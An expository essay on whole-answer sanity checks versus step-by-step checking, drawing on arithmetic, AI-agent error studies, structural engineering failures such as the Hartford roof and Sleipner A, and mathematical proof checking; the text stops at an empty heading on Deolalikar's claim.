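# Sanity checks and expert judgment of the whole in finding errors

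## Checking the answer as a whole and checking the steps

A sanity check is a quick test of whether a claim or a calculated result could be true. It catches some plainly false results but misses many others. People have used such tests on arithmetic for about a thousand years. Around 950, the Indian mathematician Aryabhata II described how to test a calculation by adding up digits, and Ibn Sina gave full details of this "Hindu method" about seventy years later. Engineers now run comparable tests on loads and costs, auditors on accounts, and mathematicians on theorems. The slower alternative is to check the work line by line.

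A whole-answer check tests a final result against outside knowledge, without following the steps that produced it. A step check tests each step of a calculation, proof or process in turn. In *How to Solve It*, the mathematician George Polya asked for both. The solver should check each step while carrying out a plan, then ask two separate questions afterwards, "Can you check the result? Can you check the argument?" The solver should also ask whether they can derive the result differently or see it at a glance. *Problem Solving via Polya*, a summary of the method, suggests trying special cases of the result and looking at the weakest point of the argument.

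### A small case: the square of 738

The square of 738 is 544,644. Suppose someone reports 54,464. A checker can tell that this is wrong without redoing the multiplication, because 738 is more than 700, and 700 squared is 490,000.

Now suppose the reported square of 738 is 544,464, with two neighbouring digits swapped. The size is fine, and the number passes casting out nines, the digit test that Aryabhata II described. That test works because a whole number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder on division by 9. The digits of 738 add up to 18, a multiple of 9, so the digits of its square must also add up to a multiple of 9, and those of 544,464 add up to 27. Swapping digits never changes their sum, so a swap always passes. The last two digits show the error, because they depend only on the last two digits of the number being squared. Since 38 squared is 1,444, the right answer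 ends in 44, not 64.

The size check catches answers that are far too small, or far too large if one takes 800 squared, 640,000, as a ceiling. Casting out nines catches every error that is not a multiple of 9, and checking the last two digits catches every error that is not a multiple of 100. An answer that is off by exactly 900, such as 545,544, passes all three checks because its size is plausible, its digits add up to 27, and it ends in 44. Between 490,000 and 640,000, 166 whole numbers pass, and 165 of them are wrong. Checking remainders on division by 11 as well would cut the 166 to 15.

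A step check goes through each step of the calculation. One way to square 738 is to split it into 700 and 38 and add three terms: 490,000 (700 squared), 53,200 (twice 700 times 38) and 1,444 (38 squared). The checker recomputes each term and then the sum. If the middle term is written as 5,320, the checker finds the missing zero and knows which term to correct.

### The forms a whole-answer check takes

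In every form, the checker brings in something that was not part of the working.

- Hard bound, a limit that no correct answer can cross. If ten people each give a whole-number rating, their average has at most one decimal place, so a reported average of 3.48 is impossible.
- Independent estimate, a rough figure from another route. An engineer compares a computed weight with a Fermi estimate, the product of a few quantities that one can guess.
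- Conserved total, a quantity that has to balance. In double-entry bookkeeping the debits must equal the credits.
- Special case, an input whose answer the checker already knows. A formula for the area of an ellipse must give the area of a circle when the two axes are equal.
- False consequence, something untrue that would follow from the result or the argument. A proof that the square root of 2 is irrational is broken if it would work just as well for the square root of 4.
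- Comparison with past cases. A calculated density for a metal looks wrong if it is lower than that of water, because most metals sink.
- Gestalt judgment, an expert's immediate verdict on a case as a whole, before the expert can list reasons. A radiologist calls a breast X-ray abnormal after a glance.

These checks differ greatly in strength. An answer that crosses a hard bound is wrong, provided the bound is right. A false consequence is nearly as strong evidence of an error. Mathematicians can use one to reveal a global error, which shows that some step must be wrong, whereas a local error is a fault in one step or small group of steps that the reader can point to. A mismatch with past cases only raises the probability that the answer is wrong. For example, most metals are denser than water, but lithium, sodium and potassium are not, so a checker who rejected every density below that of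 water would reject the correct values for these three.

Gestalt judgment is the hardest of these to assess because it has no written rule to inspect. The mathematician Terence Tao describes it as a sense of smell, an intuition that warns a person when something seems wrong, in The Decoder's *Math genius Terence Tao says that AI still can't "smell" bad math*. He was talking about flawed AI-written proofs that look perfect on the surface, where readers most need a signal other than how the lines look.

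### Why long chains need checking

A long piece of work needs more checking than the square of one number, because small chances of error accumulate. If a chain has *N* steps, and each is right with probability *p* independently of the others, the chance that all of them are right is *p*<sup>*N*</sup>. For 100 steps at 99% each, this is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%, so almost two such chains in three contain an error.

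Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a study of failures in AI agents (programs in which a language model works through a task by choosing actions and reading the results), note that at 99% per step the chance drops below one half at 69 steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to get the length *H* at which the success rate falls to a chosen level *s*:

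*H* ≈ ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

With *s* at one half, raising the accuracy of each step from 99% to 99.9% moves *H* from 69 steps to 693.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. Both assumptions often fail, with opposite effects on accuracy. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a list of words with a number attached to each, told them which word to look up at each turn, and asked for a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best of them fell below 50% within 15 turns, far sooner than a constant 99% accuracy per turn would predict. The more errors the researchers planted in the record of earlier turns, the lower the accuracy at turn 100. Models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect. The models date from 2025 and the exact figures are out of date, but the experiment shows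 that one mistake can raise the chance of the next.

Finding and repairing errors during a run can offset their accumulation. In a simple model by Wang and colleagues, a run is clean, contaminated or beyond repair. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing for good. Without repair, about 5% of runs are clean after 100 steps. If each step also brings a 25% chance of finding and removing the contamination, about 60% are clean. These probabilities are illustrative, not measured, but the model suggests how large the effect can be. A fairly unreliable check, applied repeatedly and followed by repair, can do more than a modest improvement in the steps themselves.

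The worry is much older than computers. Hume, in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, a section of the *Treatise of Human Nature*, argued that the rules of arithmetic are certain but the people who apply them are not, so that a long sum gives only probability, and less of it as the account grows longer. Merchants, on this account, seldom trust the numbers alone. They rely on "the artificial structure of the accompts" for an assurance beyond the skill of the accountant, which is an early statement of the case for a conserved total. (It has the usual gap: a payment entered under the wrong heading leaves the books in balance.)

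Hume then drew a more drastic conclusion, that the judgment that checks a sum is also fallible and needs its own check, and so on until no confidence is left. That seems too strong, because confidence ought to rise when a second method with different weaknesses reaches the same total. Hume's own mathematician grows more confident with each pass over a proof, and even more so when friends approve it. But the argument does point to a practical problem, which is that a check adds little when it shares the faults of the work.

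### Hit rate, false-alarm rate and base rate

Three quantities describe how well a check performs. The hit rate is the share of wrong answers that the check flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct answers that it flags. The base rate is the share of answers that are wrong before checking, which depends on the work being checked rather than on the check.

Casting out nines has a false-alarm rate of zero if the checker adds correctly. Its hit rate is about eight ninths if wrong answers fall at random and zero if they all come from swapped digits, so a hit rate means little without a description of the errors. One exception is Freivalds' algorithm, which tests whether one large table of numbers is the product of two others. It multiplies both sides by a random column of numbers and compares the results, which takes much less computation than redoing the product. It never flags a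 correct product, and it catches a wrong one at least half the time whatever the error. With twenty runs, each using a fresh random column, the chance of missing a wrong product is less than one in a million.

Most checks by experts have no such guarantee, and the expert has to set a threshold for objecting. A reviewer who objects to anything slightly odd will catch more errors but also reject more good work. The right threshold depends on how much harm a missed error does compared with a false alarm.

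The proportion of flags that are correct also depends on the base rate of errors. *Errors in Proofs*, by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, reports evidence that about a third of published, refereed mathematics papers contain incorrect proofs or theorems. The figure is rough because it comes from reviews by one careful reader, the mathematician George Bergman, who had written 51 of them when Lamport saw them. If 100 of 300 papers were faulty, a check with a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10% would flag 60 of the faulty papers and 20 of the 200 sound ones, so three in four flags would be right. If only 10 of 1,000 answers were wrong, the same check would flag 6 of the wrong answers and 99 of the correct ones, so about 94% of its flags would be false alarms.

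In earlier talks, Lamport had said that a third of papers contain incorrect *theorems*. On his page, he corrects this to incorrect proofs or theorems. The difference matters here because a true theorem with an incorrect proof will pass any test of the theorem alone.

### Detecting an error and locating it

You can detect an error without locating it, that is, without knowing which step went wrong. In the calculation with the missing zero, the total comes to 496,764, and its last two digits show that it is wrong but not that the error is in the middle term.

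*Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans* describes findings that radiologists can sort mammograms (breast X-rays) into normal and abnormal at above-chance rates after seeing them for half a second. Sometimes a visible lesion explains this, but radiologists also did better than chance on earlier images that showed no overt sign of cancer, from women who later developed it. Above chance is a low bar, though, and the impressions are unstable. In *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, 39 radiologists gave half-second verdicts on two occasions, and only 13 reached the minimum standard for agreement between their two sets of verdicts.

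Studies of AI checkers have directly measured the gap between detecting an error and locating it. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), a test of how well models judge the steps of AI agents, the strongest model labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but identified the first error in only 65.8% of cases. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, since picking out one step among many is harder than judging each one right or wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) gives a cleaner comparison, using AI monitors that looked for the first error in 107 faulty solutions. Giving the monitors the answer cut the share of faulty solutions they missed from 38% to 17%, but raised the share in which they placed the error too late from 21% to 35%. The figures imply that the answer hardly helped them locate errors, since when a monitor named a step, it named the right one about 42% of the time without the answer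 and 45% with it.

A checker that places the error too late has often found a real mistake but missed an earlier one. *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026) describes an AI tutor that identified step 5 of a pupil-style solution as the error because it added 3 good days instead of 2. The counting error was real, but the solution had already gone wrong before that step, so correcting step 5 would have left the original mistake in place.

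Errors can also begin long before anyone could notice them in the result, so a check at the end of a long process can leave most of the repair still to do. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In the larger of their two collections, the error typically occurred less than a fifth of the way through the run, and the visible failure came about two thirds of a run later. These positions are approximate, because an AI model annotated the runs and, where a human label existed, agreed with it to within one step 59% of the time. In 72% of all the failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but agents acted on it in only 7 runs. A problem was flagged in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the faulty belief or plan.

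### Three views

There are three views of how much weight each kind of check deserves. One is to trust the whole, so that a person who knows the subject gives more weight to a clear conflict with outside knowledge than to a chain of steps that merely looks sound. Another is to trust only the steps, because intuition about results is fallible and a surprising but true result looks just like a mistake. The mathematician Thomas Hales takes this side. Hales (2013) argues that carefully built proof-checking programs make fewer errors than mathematicians do, which is a reason to write formal proofs in a language such as Lean, so that a computer can check every step. The third view is to use both kinds of check because they find different errors. That is an empirical claim, and it holds only if each kind would catch many of the errors that the other misses.

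## Why engineers estimate an answer before trusting a calculation

Engineers have good reason to test the whole answer, because a calculation can be correct at every step and still describe the wrong structure. A structural engineer gives a computer program a description of the beams, columns, supports and loads, and the program calculates the forces. If the engineer enters a hinged joint as a rigid one, or forgets a load, the answer can be wrong even if the arithmetic is perfect, and rechecking the arithmetic would not find the error. A step-by-step check would also have to cover the description, which can run to thousands of entries.

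James Hanson (2006) points out in *Quick Methods* that the safety margins in design standards allow for most of the error from simplifying a structure or from a formula's assumptions, and that rounding errors are tiny. The standards do not account for human mistakes, so engineers have to find those themselves.

In *Error Checking and the Black Box*, the engineer Scott Jones recommends doing enough rough work beforehand to know approximately what the answer should look like. The order matters because it is easy to bend an estimate towards a number that is already on the screen.

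### How precise a Fermi estimate is

Suppose a city wants to know how much salt its roads need in a winter. Someone guesses that it has 1,000 kilometres of road, 8 metres wide, and spreads 20 grams of salt per square metre twice a day on 30 snowy days. Multiplying the five guesses gives 9,600 tonnes.

Logarithms show how far off this could be, because they turn the product into a sum. The error in the logarithm of the product is the sum of the errors in the logarithms of the guesses. If those errors are independent, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add up. With *n* guesses, each uncertain by *s* in log<sub>10</sub>, the uncertainty of the product is therefore

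σ = *s*√*n*

If each guess is good to a factor of 2, meaning the truth lies between half and twice the guess about two times in three, then *s* is log<sub>10</sub> 2, or 0.30, and five guesses give a σ of 0.67, a factor of about 4.7. The city probably needs between 2,000 and 45,000 tonnes. Two standard deviations, which should cover the truth about 95% of the time, give a factor of 22 and a range of about 430 to 213,000 tonnes.

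This is better than the factor of 32 that would result if all five guesses were off by a factor of 2 in the same direction, but it is still too loose to expose a tenfold error reliably. If errors in the logarithms follow a bell curve, a checker who objects only to results more than two standard deviations from the estimate will catch a tenfold error about 30% of the time. Objecting to any mismatch greater than tenfold raises that to 50%, but it also raises the share of correct results flagged from 5% to 14%.

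The estimate catches larger errors much more reliably. Confusing kilograms with tonnes makes a result wrong by a factor of 1,000, and the two-standard-deviation rule catches that more than 99% of the time. It would usually miss an error of a factor of about 4.4, the size of the unit mix-up behind the loss of NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter. If each of the five guesses were accurate to within about 30%, the rule would catch a tenfold error much more often, about 97% of the time.

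The formula also depends on the errors being independent. Someone who remembers one terrible winter may guess too high for the number of snowy days, the rounds of spreading and the dose, and then the errors compound instead of partly cancelling.

### Tighter checks from statics and experience

Structural engineers often have a better check than a Fermi estimate, because the upward forces at a building's supports must equal its weight plus everything it carries. Hanson advises adding up the vertical support forces in the computer's output and comparing the total with the weight the engineer expects. If ten similar floors should weigh 6,000 tonnes and the supports carry only 5,400, the model may be missing a floor. For wind and earthquake loads, the horizontal forces at the base must equal the total sideways load, which Hanson checks in two perpendicular directions. Jones warns that the output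 may include the safety factors engineers apply to loads, which would distort the comparison.

The total can be correct even when a load goes to the wrong column. The deflected shape, a usually exaggerated picture of how the structure bends under load, is more useful for finding that kind of mistake. A continuous beam should curve smoothly over a middle support, so a sharp peak there suggests that the engineer entered a hinge by accident. In Jones's experience, when a model failed to work, the fault was usually in how someone had defined the supports.

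Rules of thumb need even less work. Hanson gives a depth of about one twenty-fourth of the span for a steel beam and one eighteenth for reinforced concrete, so a concrete beam spanning 9 metres should be about 500 millimetres deep. Such a rule can make an error in the load look smaller than it is, because the bending strength of a solid rectangular beam grows with the cube of its depth if its proportions stay the same. A tenfold error in the load would make the beam about 1,080 millimetres deep, which an engineer would probably notice, but a twofold error would make it only 630 millimetres deep, which an engineer might accept.

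### How practising engineers find mistakes

Hanson asked 35 structural engineers at nine building-design firms, with a median of eight years' experience, about times they had found something unreasonable in an analysis or design. They described 67 specific instances and gave 20 examples of common problems, 87 in all. In *Preliminary Results from Teaching Students How to Evaluate the Reasonableness of Results*, Hanson and Brophy (2009) later counted 106 examples and used a separate category for absurd results.

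| How engineers found the problem | 2006 count | 2009 count |
|---|---:|---:|
| Comparing two approaches or situations | 23 | 34 |
| Past experience | 22 | 25 |
| In the field, during or after construction | 14 | 14 |
| Rule of thumb | 7 | 7 |
| Tracing the path of the load to the ground | 5 | 5 |
| Absurdly large or small result | no such category | 4 |
| Other | 14 | 17 |
| Not recalled | 2 | no such category |
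| Total | 87 | 106 |

Engineers found only 4 of the 106 errors because a number was absurd. They found 34 by comparison, for example by checking the computer's result against a hand calculation or running a second program. They found another 25 through past experience, usually by recognising a similarity to an earlier project. So most of the useful checks required a fairly specific expectation, beyond a general sense of how big things are.

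The 14 problems found in the field had got past every earlier check, and the field is the most expensive place to find them. In 39 of the 67 specific instances, one person found a mistake in another's work. Hanson takes this as support for having a second person check work, but notes that the experienced engineers in the sample spend more time reviewing others' work and may prefer not to talk about their own mistakes.

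These are shares of the mistakes that engineers found and remembered. The interviews could not cover errors that everyone missed, so the shares do not measure what fraction of all errors engineers catch. Absurd numbers may also be more common than the count suggests, because an engineer who fixes a misplaced decimal point in ten seconds has little reason to remember it years later.

### Teaching students to judge an answer

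Hanson and Brophy then tried to teach these skills to civil engineering students at Rose-Hulman Institute of Technology. For homework, students had to guess some feature of the answer, work out an approximation and only then solve the problem in full. Afterwards they had to argue that the result was reasonable and explain why their guess was or wasn't close. Any guess earned full credit, because grading the guesses would have tempted students to solve the problem first.

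The final exam included six questions, each with one reasonable answer and three unreasonable ones. Students had about five minutes per question, too little for a detailed analysis. The 34 students who took the course before the training began picked the reasonable answer 50% of the time. The next three classes, 122 trained students in total, scored 67%, 66% and 69%. Eight practising engineers who took the same test scored 92%. The trained classes scored 69% or 70% on explaining why an answer was reasonable, compared with 49% for the untrained class, and the practising engineers scored only 72%.

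This is decent evidence that part of the skill can be taught, but it is not a randomised trial, and other differences between the classes could explain some of the gain. Eight practitioners are also too few to estimate the expert level precisely. Interviews in which students judged another engineer's work were inconclusive. The groups were very small, and the trained students did better on computer results (71% against 53%) but worse on hand calculations (43% against 63%). Only three of the ten trained students who judged the computer result correctly could identify the source of the error.

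After 14 years of such teaching, Hanson reports in *Blinded by the Byte* that trained students are still worse than practitioners at picking the reasonable answer, but that students in a more advanced course are now better than practitioners at justifying it.

### The Hartford roof

The roof of the Hartford Civic Center in Connecticut was a lattice of steel bars, 91 by 110 metres, on four pylons. According to Engineers Ireland's *Hartford stadium collapse*, the designers persuaded the city to buy a state-of-the-art analysis program by saying it would save half a million dollars in construction costs. The roof collapsed under snow early on 18 January 1978, about six hours after some 5,000 people had been watching basketball under it.

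The investigators, Lev Zetlin Associates, blamed bars in the top layer that buckled, or bowed sideways under compression. *Another Look at Hartford Civic Center Coliseum Collapse* (Martin and Delatte, 2001) quotes and summarises their report. The designers had counted on bracing every 4.57 metres, but the outer bars had no effective sideways bracing over their full 9.14 metres. The force needed to buckle a slender bar falls with the square of its unbraced length, so doubling the length reduces that force to about a quarter. The worst bars were overloaded by 852%.

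The computer model left out the intermediate bars and put the roof's weight only on the main joints. The investigators concluded that a fuller model would have shown the designers the instability.

A rough estimate of the total load would not have exposed this. It might have shown that the frame weighed 23 pounds per square foot instead of the estimated 18, but the roof should have held at least 140 pounds per square foot, and the total load on the day of the collapse was 66 to 73. A hand calculation of buckling would have helped only if the engineer questioned the bracing. An engineer who copied the 4.57 metres from the design would have repeated the mistake, and might have become more confident because the results agreed.

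The building itself provided a better check. The analysis predicted that the middle of the roof would sag by 330 millimetres, but when workers had raised the frame into position, the measured sag was twice that. The designers replied that such differences were to be expected. The contractor fitting panels around the edge then found that the frame was too distorted for them to fit, and the project manager told the contractor to deal with it or take responsibility for the delay. A year after the roof was finished, a member of the public complained about the visible sag, and the engineers again said all was well.

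A factor-of-two discrepancy between a roof's measured sag and the sag predicted by a detailed analysis is serious, although the same discrepancy with a Fermi estimate built on five loose guesses would mean little. In this case, comparing the whole result with reality gave repeated warnings, but the people responsible explained them away.

The exact cause is disputed. Loomis, Loomis and Loomis argued that the bars failed by twisting, and found that this fitted both the sag during construction and the pattern of the collapse. Another consultant blamed a weld that held up the scoreboard. But the Loomis firm and Lev Zetlin Associates agreed that the design had gross errors, and Zetlin's firm thought that a second opinion would probably have found them. Penn State's *Hartford Civic Center* says that the city required independent review of large private projects but did not review this one because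 the city owned it.

### The Sleipner A platform

Sleipner A was a gas platform that Norwegian Contractors was building for Statoil, Norway's state oil company. Its concrete base was a cluster of 24 hollow cells, with small triangular spaces called tricells where the cells met. Water filled the tricells as the base went down, so their walls had to withstand the water pressure. On 23 August 1991, during a test in a fjord near Stavanger, a tricell wall failed and the base sank within 18 minutes. Collins, Vecchio and colleagues (2000), in *Failure of an Offshore Platform*, put the total loss at about $700 million.

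The designers had used finite element analysis, which divides a structure into small blocks and computes the forces on each. They used 23,000 blocks for the whole base, so the mesh of blocks was coarse at the tricells. *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (Oil & Gas Journal, 1991) reported that Statoil's investigators found the computed shear forces in the area that failed were only 53% of the correct values. Shear is the force that tends to slide one part of a wall past the next.

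A few lines of arithmetic would have exposed this. Water presses evenly on the wall, so by symmetry each end carries half the load. NAFEMS's *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), an exercise from an engineering-simulation association, uses an approximate geometry in which the wall spans 5 metres. The wall failed under about 65 metres of water, where the pressure is roughly 65 tonnes per square metre. That puts 325 tonnes on every metre of the wall's height and a little over 160 tonnes at each end, and 53% of that end load would be about 86 tonnes. The gap is obvious once someone does the sum, but a loose Fermi estimate would have missed it because it is less than a factor of two.

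Adding up the forces on the whole base would probably not have revealed the error either, because in this kind of analysis the forces at the corners of the blocks balance the applied load even when the stresses inside the blocks are badly wrong. To find the error, the engineers would have had to check this particular wall, and they had no special reason to choose it. Collins and colleagues explain that the software tested several thousand locations under several hundred combinations of loads and listed the critical ones for engineers to check by hand. It left out the ends of the tricell walls because it underestimated the load on those walls and overestimated their strength.

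NAFEMS concludes that a hand calculation would have been enough for the design and that the finite element analysis was unnecessary. That may be too optimistic, because the estimate of the wall's strength was also wrong. According to the design code's formula, the wall would hold until the water reached 120 metres, more than the 105 required with the safety margin. An engineer who had the correct load and trusted that formula would apparently still have approved the wall. Statoil's investigators likewise said that correct forces alone would not have led to a correct design, because the joint needed its own detailed analysis.

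Still, knowing the true load might have prompted the designers to add steel. Collins and colleagues calculated that extending the steel links already used lower down would have let the wall resist about 20 metres more water. The wall could then have withstood the required 70 metres, though without the full safety margin. A hand estimate would therefore have exposed the error in the load, but it might not have saved the platform.

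The engineers designed the replacement using the slide-rule methods of the first such platforms, because repairing the software would have taken too long. By the time the new computer results arrived, they had designed the whole structure by hand and the builders had finished most of it. The structure was joined to its deck in April 1993.

### Hindsight, and a test with a planted mistake

Both stories are arguably chosen because of how they ended. Writers on engineering retell disasters that a simple check might have prevented, but they have much less reason to record a hand estimate that agreed with a wrong analysis, or one that cast doubt on a correct analysis and wasted a week. The two cases show that such checks can expose serious errors, but not how often they do.

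The sociologist Ger Wackers takes the objection further in *Resonating Cultures* (2004). After studying internal reports and interviewing engineers who had worked on Sleipner A, Wackers concluded that there had been no error. The design team had broken no fixed rules and had used sound judgment, and the design had passed certified quality checks. On this view, investigators who start from a wreck look for an error and reconstruct one that was not evident to the people doing the work.

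The force on the wall was as easy to calculate before the sinking as afterwards, though Wackers has a point about where the designers could have been expected to look. Draugen Industriminne's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018) reports that the builder's own inquiry reached the same main conclusion as Statoil's, and that full-scale tests of eight sections confirmed the cause. The analysis seems to have been wrong, but it remains unclear how many competent engineers would have noticed the error.

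An experiment can avoid the problem of hindsight by planting the mistake in advance. Savoie and Frey (2012), in *Detecting Mistakes in Engineering Models*, gave 54 engineers, with a median of 12 years' experience, a computer simulation of a small catapult. The engineers had to choose one of two settings for each of seven features so that a ball would land as close as possible to a target. The researchers had swapped the masses of the aluminium and magnesium arms. Without mentioning this, they told the engineers to treat the simulation as if they had just received it from a colleague.

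Half of the engineers, chosen at random, changed one feature at a time and kept each change that helped. The others followed a standard statistical plan in which any two runs differed in four of the seven features. Each group made eight runs, and from the second run on, everyone predicted each result before seeing it. Afterwards, 14 of the 27 engineers in the one-change group expressed doubt about the results and correctly named the arm as the source, compared with 1 of 27 in the other group.

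This is probably because the effect of one change is much easier to predict. An engineer who knows that a heavier arm should shorten the throw will notice if the ball goes further. When four features change together, the engineer has to estimate four effects and add them up, and almost any result can seem plausible. Savoie and Frey therefore recommend making at least a few comparisons simple enough to understand fully, whatever plan the rest of the work follows.

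Knowledge of the subject also helped. Before using the simulation, the engineers predicted which way each of the seven changes would move the ball, and those who got more right were more likely to find the mistake. The method made a bigger difference, and the fitted coefficients imply that an engineer using the four-change plan would have needed a knowledge score about three standard deviations higher to have the same chance of finding it. The study covers one simulation, one type of mistake and one organisation, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to other work.

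Even in the better group, almost half of the engineers missed a mistake in a simple device, although they had made a prediction before nearly every run. Surprise was also an unreliable signal. Two raters watched videos of the engineers' reactions. In the one-change group, they saw surprise at 22 of 26 results (85%) where the planted mistake affected the comparison, and at 52 of 131 (40%) where it did not. By these counts, surprise was about twice as likely at a wrong result, although Savoie and Frey say it was almost four times as likely. In the four-change group, the rates were 48% and 42%, so surprise was almost useless for telling wrong results from right ones. Some engineers looked surprised when the result closely matched their own prediction.

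## Why mathematicians test a conclusion before reading its proof

Mathematicians can often test a conclusion more decisively than engineers can, because they may be able to compare it with a theorem instead of an estimate. If a proof leads to something that mathematicians know to be false, no margin of error can explain the discrepancy, so the proof is wrong. Noticing this may take minutes, even when reading the proof line by line would take months.

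### Local and global errors

Terence Tao distinguishes local from global errors in an essay on checking mathematical papers. A reader may spot a global error by knowing a counterexample to the conclusion, or by noticing that a parallel argument would prove something false or that the proof never uses a crucial hypothesis.

Tao's example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *x*<sup>*n*</sup> + *y*<sup>*n*</sup> = *z*<sup>*n*</sup> when *n* is greater than 2. Suppose someone offers a proof in which every step also works for *n* = 2. The proof would then imply that two squares never add up to a square. But 3² + 4² = 5², so at least one step must be wrong.

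Imagine, for instance, that the proof rewrites the equation as

*x*<sup>*n*</sup> = (*z* − *y*)(*z*<sup>*n*−1</sup> + *z*<sup>*n*−2</sup>*y* + … + *y*<sup>*n*−1</sup>)

and then argues that two factors of such different sizes can never multiply to an exact *n*th power. For *n* = 2 the right-hand side is (*z* − *y*)(*z* + *y*). With *z* = 5 and *y* = 4 the factors are 1 and 9, and their product is 3². In an argument this short, the numbers also point to the bad step. In a hundred-page proof they might reveal only that a local error exists somewhere.

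A counterexample to the conclusion refutes the theorem, but a parallel argument refutes only the proof, so the theorem may still be true, as Fermat's Last Theorem is. An unused hypothesis is weaker evidence of an error, because the theorem may not need the hypothesis, or the proof may cite an earlier result that depends on it.

Tao argues that global errors are quicker to find than local ones but harder to repair. An author can often fix a bad step by proving the same intermediate result another way. That doesn't help if a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would also apply to *n* = 2, where the theorem is false. The author has to add something that separates 2 from the larger exponents, and that may be the whole difficulty of the problem.

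Tao also points out that people can use heuristics to look for errors, though not to prove a theorem. A rough argument that a result is too strong is a good reason to look harder at someone else's proof. If the heuristic is mistaken, the main harm is some wasted reading.

The computer scientist Richard Lipton (2010), in *Deolalikar Responds To Issues About His P≠NP Proof*, describes using the same test on his own unfinished work. He drops an idea when he notices that a slight variation would prove something false, or would solve an open problem that the method looks too weak for. In one of his examples, someone claims to prove that the "non-trivial" zeros of the zeta function lie symmetrically about the line at ½, but never uses the fact that they are non-trivial. The function also has trivial zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, so the same proof would apply to −2 and make its mirror image, 3,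 a zero. The function is about 1.2 at 3, so the proof is wrong. Several readers replied that the non-trivial zeros really are symmetric about that line, so the example is a bad proof of a true statement.

Another reader told a story about the number theorist Serge Lang. A former student called him with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the zeros of the zeta function. Lang rejected the proof without going through its argument. He asked which properties of the zeta function it used, then replied that another function had all of them but did not satisfy the conclusion.

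This kind of objection is weaker when the author is deliberately disputing the accepted fact. In 2011 Edward Nelson claimed that the standard axioms of arithmetic contradict each other. Almost no mathematicians believed him, but their disbelief was hardly an answer to his argument. Klowden and Tao (2026) recount in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* that Nelson withdrew the claim after someone pointed out a subtle flaw in the argument.

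### Why a proof about 3SAT has to fail for 2SAT

A useful test of this kind in computer science comes from two puzzles that look almost alike. In one of them, 3SAT, the solver must set variables to true or false so that every clause in a list is satisfied. Each clause gives three conditions, such as "*a* is true, or *b* is true, or *c* is false", and is satisfied if at least one of them holds. With 100 variables there are 2<sup>100</sup> possible settings, about 10<sup>30</sup>, which is too many to try.

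P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. 3SAT is in NP because checking one setting against the clauses is easy. It is also NP-complete, so a fast method for 3SAT would give a fast method for everything in NP. Proving that 3SAT has no fast method would therefore prove P ≠ NP.

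2SAT is the same puzzle with two conditions in each clause. It has just as many settings, but it is easy to solve. If a clause requires *a* or *b*, then making *a* false forces *b* to be true, which may force another condition through another clause, and so on. The solver picks a variable, tries one value and follows the chain. If the chain reaches a contradiction, the solver tries the other value, and if both values fail, the puzzle has no solution. If a chain ends without a contradiction, it has satisfied every clause in which it made a condition false, so the solver can keep those values permanently. For 100 variables this takes at most 200 chains. In 3SAT, making one condition false still leaves a choice between two others, so the chains branch.

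In a common bad proof that P ≠ NP, the argument is that 3SAT must take exponential time because there are exponentially many settings and each takes some time to rule out. The same argument applies word for word to 2SAT, which does not take exponential time. The local error is the assumption that an algorithm must rule out settings one at a time. In his January 2008 blog post *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson uses 3SAT and 2SAT to illustrate an approach that proves too much.

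A commenter on the post, who reviews such papers, recalled one author's defense of a proof of this type. The author said the key lemma held for 3SAT but failed for 2SAT, because 2SAT has a fast algorithm. That is circular, since the lemma was supposed to show that 3SAT has no fast algorithm.

### The graph isomorphism preprint

Aaronson wrote the post after readers asked about a preprint by the mathematician Shmuel Friedland, who claimed a fast method for the graph isomorphism problem. Two graphs, or networks, are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. There are about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> ways to relabel 20 points, and in 2008 nobody knew a method that was fast for all networks.

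Friedland wanted to replace the search with linear programming, a fast way of solving systems of linear equations and inequalities. The method requires a description of a many-dimensional shape whose corners correspond to pairs of relabellings. There are far too many corners to list, but Friedland claimed that for *n* points, about 4*n*³ equations in *n*⁴ non-negative unknowns described the shape exactly. For 20 points, that is about 32,000 equations in 160,000 unknowns, which is large but manageable.

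The objection to the specific step was that those equations describe a bigger shape than the intended one. In the third version of the preprint *On the graph isomorphism problem*, Friedland (2008) credits Babai, Melkebeek, Rosenberg and Vavasis with pointing out the error, and includes an example from Rosenberg that satisfies all the equations but lies outside the intended shape. Cai, Lu and Xia (2008) gave such examples for every *n* from 4 upwards in *A Family of Counter Examples to an Approach to Graph Isomorphism*.

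The global objection came from Noga Alon and László Babai. They noticed that much the same approach, with inequalities in place of some equations, applies to subgraph isomorphism, the problem of deciding whether a smaller network fits inside a larger one. That problem is NP-complete, so if Friedland's equations had been enough, P would equal NP.

Neither Friedland nor Cai and colleagues say which objection came first. The second version, dated 4 January, already called the claimed equality "probably wrong", and by the next day Aaronson had linked to the argument about P = NP. Before that, three of Aaronson's readers had said the paper looked good.

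Rosenberg's example showed that the claim was false. The global objection could not do that alone, since nobody had proved that P and NP differ. But it showed why more equations were unlikely to save the method, because any short and exact description of the shape would be too powerful. Friedland accepted this. He wrote that the method probably needs exponentially many equations and does not seem to be the right approach.

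Rosenberg's example tests the conclusion of one lemma, not of the whole paper. A reader can use it to reject the lemma without finding the error in its proof.

### Deolalikar's claim that P ≠ NP

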